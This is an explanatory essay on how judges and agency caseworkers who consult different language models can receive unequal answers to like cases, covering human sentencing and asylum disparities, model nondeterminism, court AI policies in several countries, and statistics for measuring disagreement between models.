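# When officials consult different AI models: unequal answers to like cases in courts and agencies

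## Like cases, human inconsistency and language models

Judges, tribunal members, caseworkers, regulators and other officials who decide cases for the state increasingly ask language models legal and factual questions. A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to a written request. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples, each from a different company. Different models can answer the same question differently, so the outcome of a case may depend on which model the official used.

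Suppose two warehouse workers resign on the same day after their employer cuts their hours by a third, and both claim unemployment benefit. The law pays benefit to people who resign only if they had good cause. The workers' files are identical but go to different caseworkers in the same office. One caseworker asks a company's model whether a cut of that size is good cause and gets a yes. The other asks a different company's model and gets a no. If both caseworkers follow the advice, one worker receives benefit and the other receives nothing, even though the law and the facts are the same in both cases.

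### Consistency and correctness

The example violates the old principle that the state should treat like cases alike. Two cases are alike when they match in every legally relevant respect, and which caseworker handles them is not legally relevant. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) says people value this principle partly because it is fair to the parties and partly because it makes outcomes predictable, so that people can settle a dispute without a trial when they can predict the result. It also quotes Robert Jackson, who as US Attorney General in 1940 called it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a judgment should depend on the judge's personality.

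Consistency is different from correctness. If both caseworkers had asked the model that answered no, they would have treated the two workers equally, but if the cut was good cause in law, both caseworkers would have been wrong. In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrate the difference with two teams of shooters. One team's shots all land low and to the left of the bullseye, a shared error that the book calls bias. The other team's shots scatter all over the target. The book calls this scatter noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgments that ought to match. Anyone can measure the scatter without knowing where the bullseye is, so researchers can study inconsistency in law even where the right answer is in dispute.

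In a hard case, one on which competent lawyers disagree, the two caseworkers can reach different results without either making a mistake. The workers whose cases they handled are still treated differently. Deciding whether that is unfair or unlawful requires a separate moral and legal argument.

### How far human officials differ

Officials disagreed about like cases long before they had software to consult. The most direct way to measure this disagreement is to give many officials the same file. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an experiment from the early 1970s in which 50 federal judges in the region around New York received identical reports on convicted offenders and proposed a sentence for each. The proposals for one offender ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Exercises on paper can exaggerate disagreement.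 The judges saw no defendant and heard no argument, and a later reanalysis attributed much of the spread to their different assumptions about parole.

Real cases avoid those weaknesses, but two trial judges almost never decide the same one. Researchers can still compare judges in the many US courts that assign cases at random. Over enough cases, every judge in a courthouse gets about the same mix of serious and minor crimes and of strong and weak evidence. If one judge's average sentence is still well above a colleague's, the difference must come from the judges rather than the cases. The comparison works only within a courthouse, because different towns produce different cases. It also needs many cases per judge, because a short run of serious crimes can make a lenient judge look harsh.

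Anderson and colleagues applied this method to 77,201 federal cases from 26 court offices, filed between 1981 and 1993. To check that assignment was random, they tested whether the judges in each office had similar shares of drug, violent, fraud and other cases, and they left out the offices that failed. They then estimated the expected gap between the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office. In 1986–87 it was 4.9 months, or 17 percent of the overall average sentence of 29 months.

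The Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, confined judges to a narrow range of sentences. Judges found the range by looking up the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record in a grid of 258 boxes. In 1988–93 the expected gap was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. It shrank less in months than in percent because the average sentence had grown to 35 months. The guidelines may not explain the whole reduction, because Congress had enacted mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. Their figures also cover the sentences judges pronounced, not the time offenders served. Parole officials may have evened out the time served by offenders sentenced before the guidelines, but the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which called for the guidelines, abolished parole for those sentenced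 under them. The gaps also did not close permanently. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses US government records, found statistically significant differences between the median sentences of judges in the same courthouse in three out of four federal district courts.

Asylum decisions show much larger gaps. A person wins asylum in the United States by proving a well-founded fear of persecution at home, and the official must decide both how the law applies and whether the applicant is telling the truth. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analysed about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants,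 while others granted it to as many as 68 percent. The researchers point out that Congress had considered a 17 percent gap in sentencing serious enough to legislate against.

These figures are not directly comparable, however. The 17 percent is the expected gap between two typical judges, whereas 5 and 88 percent are the grant rates of two judges far apart in the same court, and a court with many judges is more likely to contain extreme ones. The disparity among asylum judges was still severe by a better measure of the ordinary applicant's risk, since half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50 percent above or below the court's average.

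The disparity between judges has persisted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that over the six years to August 2025, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York City. Part of the spread may reflect real differences between caseloads, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) warns, because the rates combine applicants of all nationalities and some judges now hear specialised sets of cases. But caseloads seem unlikely to explain a gap of 92 percentage points.

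Asylum applicants can receive more equal treatment without receiving more accurate decisions. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94 percent of asylum cases in June 2026. During fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38 percent of the bench at the end of fiscal year 2024. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. When nearly every applicant loses, most judges' grant rates cannot differ much, whether the denials are right or wrong.

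Comparing grant rates or average sentences also understates disagreement between judges. Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Level noise is the difference between a generally tough judge and a generally lenient one. Occasion noise is the difference between one judge's decisions on a good day and on a bad day. Pattern noise, often the largest part, arises because judges rank cases differently. For example, one may be hard on repeat offenders and another on people who prey on the vulnerable. Two judges with opposite views could disagree about every defendant and still have identical averages. In one study that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years.

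Scholars disagree about how much of this inconsistency a legal system should try to remove. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas for asylum judges and recommended better training and stronger appeals. In a reply summarised in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky still cautioned against drastic responses to the disparities.

### Why software can give varying answers

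Sunstein (2022) argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment. This reasoning holds for a formula that turns a claimant's age, income and record into a score, because the same inputs give the same score whoever enters them, but a language model works differently.

The official gives the model a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions and case materials. The model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Suppose the next token will be the answer to a yes-or-no question, and at the ordinary temperature the model gives "yes" a probability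 of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Sampling will then produce "no" in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be "yes" every time.

In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The order depends on how many requests the company's server is processing together, which varies with how many other people are using the model. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When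 the researchers rewrote the software so that the additions always ran in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. But in a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

Both birthplaces are true, and much variation of this kind is harmless. The trouble is that it probably also affects hard legal cases. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' grammar and translation, cites research showing that the variation left at temperature 0 is confined to the few items on which two options are nearly tied. Hard legal cases are likely to involve near ties, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that leading models changed their answer about who should win the same dispute at temperature 0.

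Many users can no longer set a model's temperature. GPT-5 does not allow it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, tells customers that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting.

### Where unequal advice comes from

The two caseworkers received opposite answers, but the cause is not clear from the answers alone. Either model might have changed its answer on a second try, or each might have repeated its own answer every time. It is also possible that one caseworker attached the employer's letter and the other forgot. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

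Within-model instability means that the same version of a model gives different answers to the same prompt. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a study that ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with settings meant to keep the answers as steady as possible. Answers counted as consistent if their reasoning and outcome matched, even if the wording differed. On multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, the models were 97 to 100 percent consistent. When they had to apply the law to new facts, consistency fell to between 62 and 92 percent on simpler tasks and between 17 and 61 percent on complex ones. Because these figures also count differences in reasoning, a claimant's result would change less often than they suggest. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

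Between-model disagreement means that different models give different answers to the same prompt. Two versions of one product can also disagree, because an update changes the model, so two officials who both use Claude may be consulting different models. This kind of disagreement would remain even if each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, therefore measures each model's consistency separately from disagreement between models. After repeated runs had established which of two answers each model usually preferred, a pair of OpenAI models still agreed on only 22 of 29 questions.

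Officials also write different prompts and supply different documents. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested the small model GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 and found distinct texts in about 24 percent of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57 percent when the researchers altered it. Those figures count any change of wording, but conclusions can change too. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025) found that changing the format of a question could wildly change a model's reading of a legal text.

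The same change of prompt can move different models in opposite directions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the study, telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 points. GPT-5's rate was already at its maximum and did not change. An office that gives all its staff the same prompt but lets them choose their own models could therefore widen the differences between the answers they get.

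Bias against a group is a different problem from all of these. A model that gave worse answers to people who write in a certain dialect would be biased even if it never varied and every official used it. A model could also give erratic answers to everyone without favouring any group. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) separated the two problems by rewriting consumer complaints in the styles of different kinds of people without changing the facts. Two versions of one complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. In the system that the study examined most closely for causes, the type of person suggested by the style explained an estimated 1.6 percent of the variation between versions of a complaint. A check for discrimination would have missed the rest, most of which came from such things as which model had done the rewriting, the particular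 paraphrase and the order of the answer options.

None of this means that models are less consistent than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that human answers to challenging legal questions varied far more than model answers did; on a question about a landlord's notice, most models gave the same number, 24. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found much more disagreement between people than between models, across several model families, settings and prompt wordings. But on Rizner and Krzus's contract question, the rates at which five leading models recommended breach spanned 96 percentage points. How much models agree depends heavily on what the official asks.

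The effect of consulting different models also depends on how often the officials already agreed. If one San Francisco judge grants 97 percent of claims and another grants 5 percent, and their caseloads are comparable, they would disagree on at least 92 of every 100 files they both read. Advice from two models that differed on 10 files in 100 would bring those judges much closer together, if they followed it. In a benefits office where caseworkers already agree on 98 files in 100, the same two models could increase disagreement.

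## How officials come to use different models

An official working on a case may open a chatbot of their own choice, use a legal research product that runs on a language model they never see, or log in to a system that their court or agency supplies. With any of these, the model can later change without the official doing anything.

### The official's own chatbot

Judges in the same Brazilian state have made very different choices about AI. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) includes interviews with Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo civil judge whose whole team uses Gemini, and Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in the same state's courts who pays for Claude. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in nearby Guarulhos, discourages her staff from using AI and asks them to tell her when they use it and for what.

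These judges could get different answers even if they shared a chatbot. Corcioli has gradually refined a standard prompt that lists the points to check in each type of case and the legal positions he usually takes. If a colleague used Gemini with other instructions, some of the difference between their answers would come from the judges' own views rather than the software.

Brazil's rules let some judges choose their own AI tools. In February 2025 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, approved a resolution that lets judges use AI under human supervision. According to Itabira Online, judges and staff should preferably use tools that their court provides and monitors, but judges whose court offers none may get their own chatbot. Galf reports that they must then tell the court. In the state of Minas Gerais, where the court has its own tool, an aide to one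 judge told Galf that their chambers still used private tools such as ChatGPT without reporting it.

The most detailed figures on which products judges use come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues asked a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges in December 2025 how often they used each of twelve named AI products in judicial work. The survey received 112 responses. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one of the products, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

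| Product | Judges who have used it at work | Judges who use it weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.7% | 0% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 0% |
| Vincent AI | 0.9% | 0% |
| Harvey, Legora | 0% | 0% |

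Fewer than half of the 112 judges had used Westlaw's tools, the most popular. The chance that two of the judges picked at random had both used them was only about one in seven. The exact percentages are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges took part.

Sometimes someone other than the judge picks the tool. In the same survey, 39.8 percent of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, compared with 30.0 percent who did so themselves, and some did not know whether their staff used it. One judge said that a law clerk (a lawyer who assists the judge) wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake, and the judge did not know which tool had produced it.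 Another judge did not use AI but received research findings from a spouse who did.

Each judge sets the policy for their own chambers. A third of those surveyed permitted staff to use AI, 20.4 percent prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. A ban may not prevent all AI use. One judge reported reading Gemini's answers when they appeared in a Google search, and Ho and Martin (2026) point out in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that it is unclear whether bans cover such searches.

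### Models inside legal research products

Lawyers have long used Westlaw and Lexis to search libraries of cases and statutes. In the AI versions, an official types a question and the software searches the library for relevant documents. It then puts those documents, the question and the company's instructions into a prompt, and a language model writes the answer. The official sees the answer but may not see the full prompt or the name of the model.

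Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* reports that Westlaw's product draws on the "ChatGPT 5 family". A judge who uses Westlaw and a colleague who uses ChatGPT may therefore both consult OpenAI's models, perhaps the same version. They can still receive different answers, because the two products retrieve different documents and add different instructions. The list of products in the federal survey is a poor guide to how many models are in use, since products may share a model or use several.

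The choice between a research product and a general chatbot can matter a great deal. Ho and Martin report that, when they tried to find all the federal crimes in the US Code, a Westlaw tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121 provisions. In August 2026 they asked the same tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions, and for Tennessee, which has an Open Meetings Act, it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but its answers were substantially better for at least seven of ten states.

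These tests compare whole products, so they cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the search. They also concern finding law, not deciding who should win. But a judge cannot apply a statute without knowing it exists, so two judges with identical legal views could reach different results because one used the weaker research tool. Ho and Martin favour giving courts access to the general models that did better.

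### Systems that courts and agencies supply

A court can reduce this variety by giving everyone the same tool. New Jersey's state courts have built one on a publicly available language model and run it inside their own secure systems. According to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, the tool had 11 pilot users in early 2025 and later grew to more than 2,000. No such system covers the US federal courts. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who also worked on the survey of judges, told Law360 that there were no common standards and that the 94 federal districts had in effect 94 independent IT departments. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, Judge Nichole Patton did not know whether any colleagues used AI or, if they did, which tools they used.

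In England and Wales the supplier is Microsoft. A minister's answer of November 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), stated that judges and civil servants in the Ministry of Justice had received secure versions of Copilot. An answer a month earlier, also in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), said that the Judicial Office had bought 300 Copilot 365 licences for leadership judges, such as the Lady Chief Justice. Judges with the same supplier can therefore have different editions of its product. Some judges can apparently still use public AI tools too, since guidance in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reminds judges not to enter private information into them.

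Brazil's courts have national rules on AI but use many different systems. *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), counted 82 court projects that used generative AI and 17 more that combined it with prediction. Across all types of AI, 92 projects were finished and in regular use. The Supreme Court developed a tool called MarIA with technology companies that answered a public call. The Minas Gerais court has its own assistant, which drafts documents, summarises files and connects directly to the court's cases. Even if the CNJ approves and monitors all these systems, they may give different answers.

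China has pursued consistency more directly. Its Same Type Case Reference system finds earlier decisions in similar cases for judges to compare with their own, and some courts use software that drafts judgments. The programmes are local as well as national, so judges in different places may still work with different software. South Korea's Supreme Court has chosen to develop its own language model. Ho and Martin report that the project cost more than $7 million and that the model, trained on internal court data, specialises in sentencing. They doubt that US courts, which struggle with more basic technology, could do the same.

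Ho and Martin would instead give judges several companies' models behind one secure login, at first only for work with public records. Stanford University already runs such a "playground" for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help, and model fees in the tens of thousands of dollars a month. Judges could ask several models the same question and see where the answers differ. If courts later allowed the playground in live cases, two judges on the same official system could still rely on different models.

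An agency can instruct its caseworkers to use a particular tool, but a ministry has less power over judges. The minister began the answer about Copilot by noting that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and sets its own AI policies. When an agency chooses one tool for everybody, differences between models should arise less between colleagues in the same office than between agencies, regional offices or years.

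The available figures on agencies are much less detailed than those from the survey of US judges. Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, reports that 59 percent of Brazil's federal and state public bodies use AI, compared with 27 percent of city governments and 94 percent of judicial bodies. A benefits agency could be in the 59 percent because a model advises its caseworkers on claims, or because a chatbot on its website gives out opening hours. The figures also leave out which models the agencies use and whether staff can choose between them. The British answers at least include the name of a product, but a count of licences would be the same whether civil servants used Copilot to tidy emails or to ask whether a claimant had good cause to resign.

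### Rules about tasks

Courts that regulate their judges' use of AI have mostly focused on what judges may use it for. On 4 September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced common guidelines. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), judges may use generative AI for certain supporting tasks, but not to replace their reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation. The announcement, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations.

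According to the Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the guidelines are meant particularly for courts that do not yet have their own authorised, secure tool. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, describes an earlier trial that let some 20 Superior Court judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for making decisions. Eleven months later, no secure tool was in general use in the province's courts, according to Vernier (2026) in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*. Until such a tool is available, two Quebec judges can keep to the permitted tasks and still use different models.

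Rules elsewhere in Canada follow a similar pattern. The Canadian Judicial Council, whose guidance covers federally appointed judges, updated its guidelines in October 2026 and sorted uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited (Vernier, 2026, *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*). Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the council's guidelines shaped their judges' approach, while some others had no AI policy yet (*How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*).

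South Africa's judges do not yet have a final policy on AI. At a conference in July 2026 they resolved that a committee should finish the existing draft and called for clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the draft was still unfinished in October because of concerns about governance and data security. Meanwhile, individual judges have decided for themselves which uses are acceptable. In *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in January 2025, Judge Bezuidenhout asked ChatGPT about a case that a lawyer had cited and got the false answer that it existed. The judge called reliance on AI for legal research "irresponsible and downright unprofessional". In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, Judge Wentzel-Thompson used ChatGPT to match a borrower's payments to the bank's ledger and disclosed this in the judgment.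 The two judges do not necessarily disagree, since matching payments is a different task from finding precedents.

Judges can lack a common approach to AI before many of them use it, as in Australia. *'Lack of uniformity': Courts, tribunals have an AI consistency problem* (Neilson, 2026) reports a speech in which Justice Emilios Kyrou of the Federal Court said that generative AI had not yet had a "significant impact" on how judges and tribunal members personally do their work. He described a "lack of uniformity" in how well they understood AI and how much it worried them. They had no comprehensive training, and Kyrou did not use AI himself because he did not understand it well enough. His remarks suggest that judges who take up AI will start from very different ideas of when to trust it, though they are not evidence that Australian litigants have received different outcomes.

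### Whether the model comes before or after the decision

Differences between models matter most when an official reads the model's answer before deciding. Madeira Dezem told Galf that he reads the file and decides the case before asking Claude for a draft based on one of his own templates. He opposes discussing the merits with a model before deciding because he thinks it biases the judge. Switching to Gemini might change the wording of his judgments but probably not who wins.

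Corcioli brings the model in earlier. In complex cases he does his own analysis first, then discusses the case with Gemini, usually giving it some direction. In repetitive cases he sometimes enters only his standard prompt, and he and his team then check the result against the file and correct it. In those cases the model proposes an approach before the judge has settled on one, so a different model could give him a different starting point.

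Few US federal judges say they use AI to inform or make decisions. Jaitley and colleagues report that, of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, five (4.5 percent) used it to inform decisions and two (1.8 percent) to make them. Another two used it to draft documents that courts file in cases, such as orders and opinions. The true numbers may be higher, since judges have a reason not to admit that software makes their decisions. Some had also forgotten or discounted their own use. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had reported, a few questions earlier, that they used at least one of the named products.

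For other tasks, using different models plainly does no harm to consistency. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes English judges using AI to suggest anonymised versions of judgments they have already written. If two models suggested different ways of hiding a child's name, the family would still get the same result.

Research and summaries are harder to classify. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool to research a question during a hearing. The answer could affect how he ruled, even though he had not delegated the decision. In the South African car case, ChatGPT did only bookkeeping, but this was central to the dispute because the borrower's defence was that the bank had failed to credit his payments. The judge checked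 the result, found it accurate and ordered the borrower to return the car.

Regulators face the same difficulty when they summarise public comments on a proposed rule. In a demonstration, Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to examine objections to the US government's repeal of a set of environmental regulations, a proposal that had drawn 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the model searched the comments, read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with quotations and citations. Ho and Martin then found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. It could have missed an objection that only one organisation raised, and a reader of the polished memo would not have known. A second model with a different search strategy might have found that objection and missed another. Officials who asked the two models only for a summary would then have different arguments to answer,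 even though neither model had offered an opinion on the rule.

### Updates and changes of supplier

The two South African judges who consulted ChatGPT almost certainly used different versions of it. One used it in a case decided in January 2025 and the other in a case decided in August 2026, and OpenAI released several new models in between. Wentzel-Thompson's disclosure, as Mawson quotes it, refers to "Chat GBT" [sic] but doesn't give the version.

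Updates are even harder to notice in a product that does not display its model. Thomson Reuters could move Westlaw to a new model, and New Jersey's courts could replace the model in their in-house tool, without changing anything on the judge's screen. The judge would have no reason to suspect that the tool might now answer the same question differently.

A company could also give different customers different versions at the same time. Ho and Martin worry about this because AI companies are increasingly parties to lawsuits and may not want judges to see their products' faults. They compare this to Uber, which identified officials who were policing it and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived. That episode shows that a company can do this, but it isn't evidence that any AI company has done it to a court. Ho and Martin want courts to negotiate contracts that limit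 a company's ability to treat judicial users differently.

Like cases can also get different answers when an agency changes supplier. Suppose a benefits office gives all its caseworkers one company's model in January and switches to a cheaper rival in July. If two workers with identical facts resign over a cut in hours, the one who claims in June may receive benefit and the one who claims in August may not. No caseworker chose a model, and anyone who compared the caseworkers with each other in either month would find them consistent. To find the inconsistency, a reviewer would have to know when the switch took place, compare decisions from before and after it, and rule out other causes, such as a change in the law or in the kinds of claims people were making.

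### Missing records

To find out how often the choice of model changes results, a researcher would need to know which version an official consulted in each case, the prompt and the answer. The Minas Gerais court already collects some of this information. Its assistant records which judge used it, in which case and with what prompts, according to Rafael Niepce, the judge who heads the court's AI committee. With such records, a researcher could send the same prompts to another model and count how often the answer changed. But the log cannot include judges' and staff's use of private ChatGPT accounts, and Galf's interviews show that at least one chambers in the state uses private tools.

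Most other evidence does not connect models to cases. The US survey records which products judges have used but not in which cases, and the British figures count licences. Judgments seldom show which model a judge used, because in many places judges need not mention AI. Disclosure is optional in Brazil, where only 5.5 percent of judges systematically report their use of AI, according to CNJ data in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Madeira Dezem wants disclosure to be compulsory because he thinks it is confusing if one judge reports using AI and another does not. A few US opinions, including those in *Snell*, *Deleon* and *Ross*, do name the chatbots that judges consulted. This evidence is not enough to estimate how many people have won or lost because of their official's choice of model.

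The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Some are known because a careful judge disclosed using AI, as Wentzel-Thompson did. Others are known because of serious errors. One Brazilian court aide told Galf about a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it after one of the parties questioned it. Two US federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft orders containing invented material. A well-reasoned decision would attract no such attention, even if it would have gone the other way with a different model.

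## Measuring disagreement between models and finding its sources

Courts and agencies rarely record which model an official consulted, so researchers mostly study disagreement outside live cases, by giving several models the same files and comparing the answers. Their results depend on the statistic they use and on whether they ask each model once or many times.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two deciders give the same answer. Suppose a benefits agency tests models A and B on the same 100 claims, most of them weak:

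| | B grants | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grants | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| A refuses | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The models' agreement rate is 89 percent, mostly because both refuse 85 of the 100 claims. At least one model would grant each of the other 15, and in 11 of those the claimant's success depends on which model the caseworker asks.

When one outcome is rare, even random decisions produce a high agreement rate. If A granted 14 claims by lottery and B granted 5 by a separate lottery, they would both grant a given claim with probability 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007 and both refuse it with probability 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.817. They would therefore agree on about 82.4 percent of claims by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most there could have been:

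kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the table, this gives (0.89 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that grade other models' answers and concluded that the uncorrected agreement rate systematically overstates how well such models tell good answers from bad.

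Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose the agency tests a stronger batch of 100 claims. Both models grant 45, both refuse 44, and they split 10 to 1 on the rest, as before. The agreement rate is still 89 percent, but kappa rises to 0.78, even though the choice of model affects 11 claimants in each batch. The agreement rate is therefore better for measuring how many people are affected, while kappa is better for judging whether the models pick out the same claims.

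Neither number shows which model is more generous. In the table, A grants 14 claims and B grants 5, so they would disagree on at least 9 claims even if A granted every claim that B did. Most of the 11 disagreements therefore arise because A is more lenient overall, which Sibony and Sunstein would call level noise. Real tests can be just as lopsided. On 99 consumer disputes described in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer 3 times and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 14 times.

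### Separating instability from disagreement

The table holds only one answer from each model to each claim, so it cannot show whether models disagree because they tend toward different answers or because the same model's answer can change when it is asked again.

Suppose that each time someone asks about a particular claim, model A favours the claimant with probability *a* and model B does so with probability *b*, and that all runs are independent. The models disagree if A favours the claimant and B does not, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*), or if B does and A does not, which has probability *b*(1 − *a*). The total probability of disagreement is therefore *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

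Suppose the agency asks each model twice. A gives two different answers with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and B does so with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). The average of these probabilities is *a* + *b* − *a*² − *b*². Subtracting it from the probability that the models disagree with each other leaves *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*², which is (*a* − *b*)². The probability that two models disagree is therefore the average probability that each disagrees with itself, plus the square of the difference between their leanings.

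If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the models disagree 66 percent of the time. Two runs of model A on the same case disagree 18 percent of the time, and two runs of model B disagree 42 percent of the time, for an average of 30 percent. The other 36 percentage points come from the difference between the models.

This matters for the choice of remedy. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the models disagree half the time, but giving every caseworker the same model would not help, because two runs of that model would disagree just as often. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the models always disagree, and a single shared model would end the inconsistency. Researchers have to run each model repeatedly on the same claims to tell these situations apart. If two models are run only once and differ on 20 claims in 100, they might have fixed and opposite answers on those 20, or they might have the same probability of each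 answer on every claim, with 40 claims decided at random with even odds and half of those happening to differ.

Running a model only a few times is a weak test of whether its answers are stable. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, acknowledges that in a five-run design, a model that departs from its usual answer on 45 percent of runs will still give five identical answers about one time in twenty. A thousand identical answers would rule out, at the same level of confidence, a departure rate above about 0.3 percent.

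The study reported in the National Law Review used 1,000 runs, on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were least consistent in legal research, where they had to identify and cite authorities. Every model was less than 26 percent consistent on complex research tasks, and consistency ranged from 21 to 75 percent on simpler ones. The study's author argues that people's inconsistency tends to follow patterns, such as fatigue, whereas the models' variation is random noise with no discernible trigger. Because these percentages compare each model with itself, they measure instability precisely but don't show how far the four models' leanings differed.

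*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models, tested 39 models on public-sector work such as summarising official documents and answering questions about them. The model GPT-4o mini graded some of the answers. To see how much the scores depended on the grader, the researchers had GPT-4o mini grade samples of 200 answers ten times, and had three models from different companies (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) each grade 200 answers on every measure of quality.

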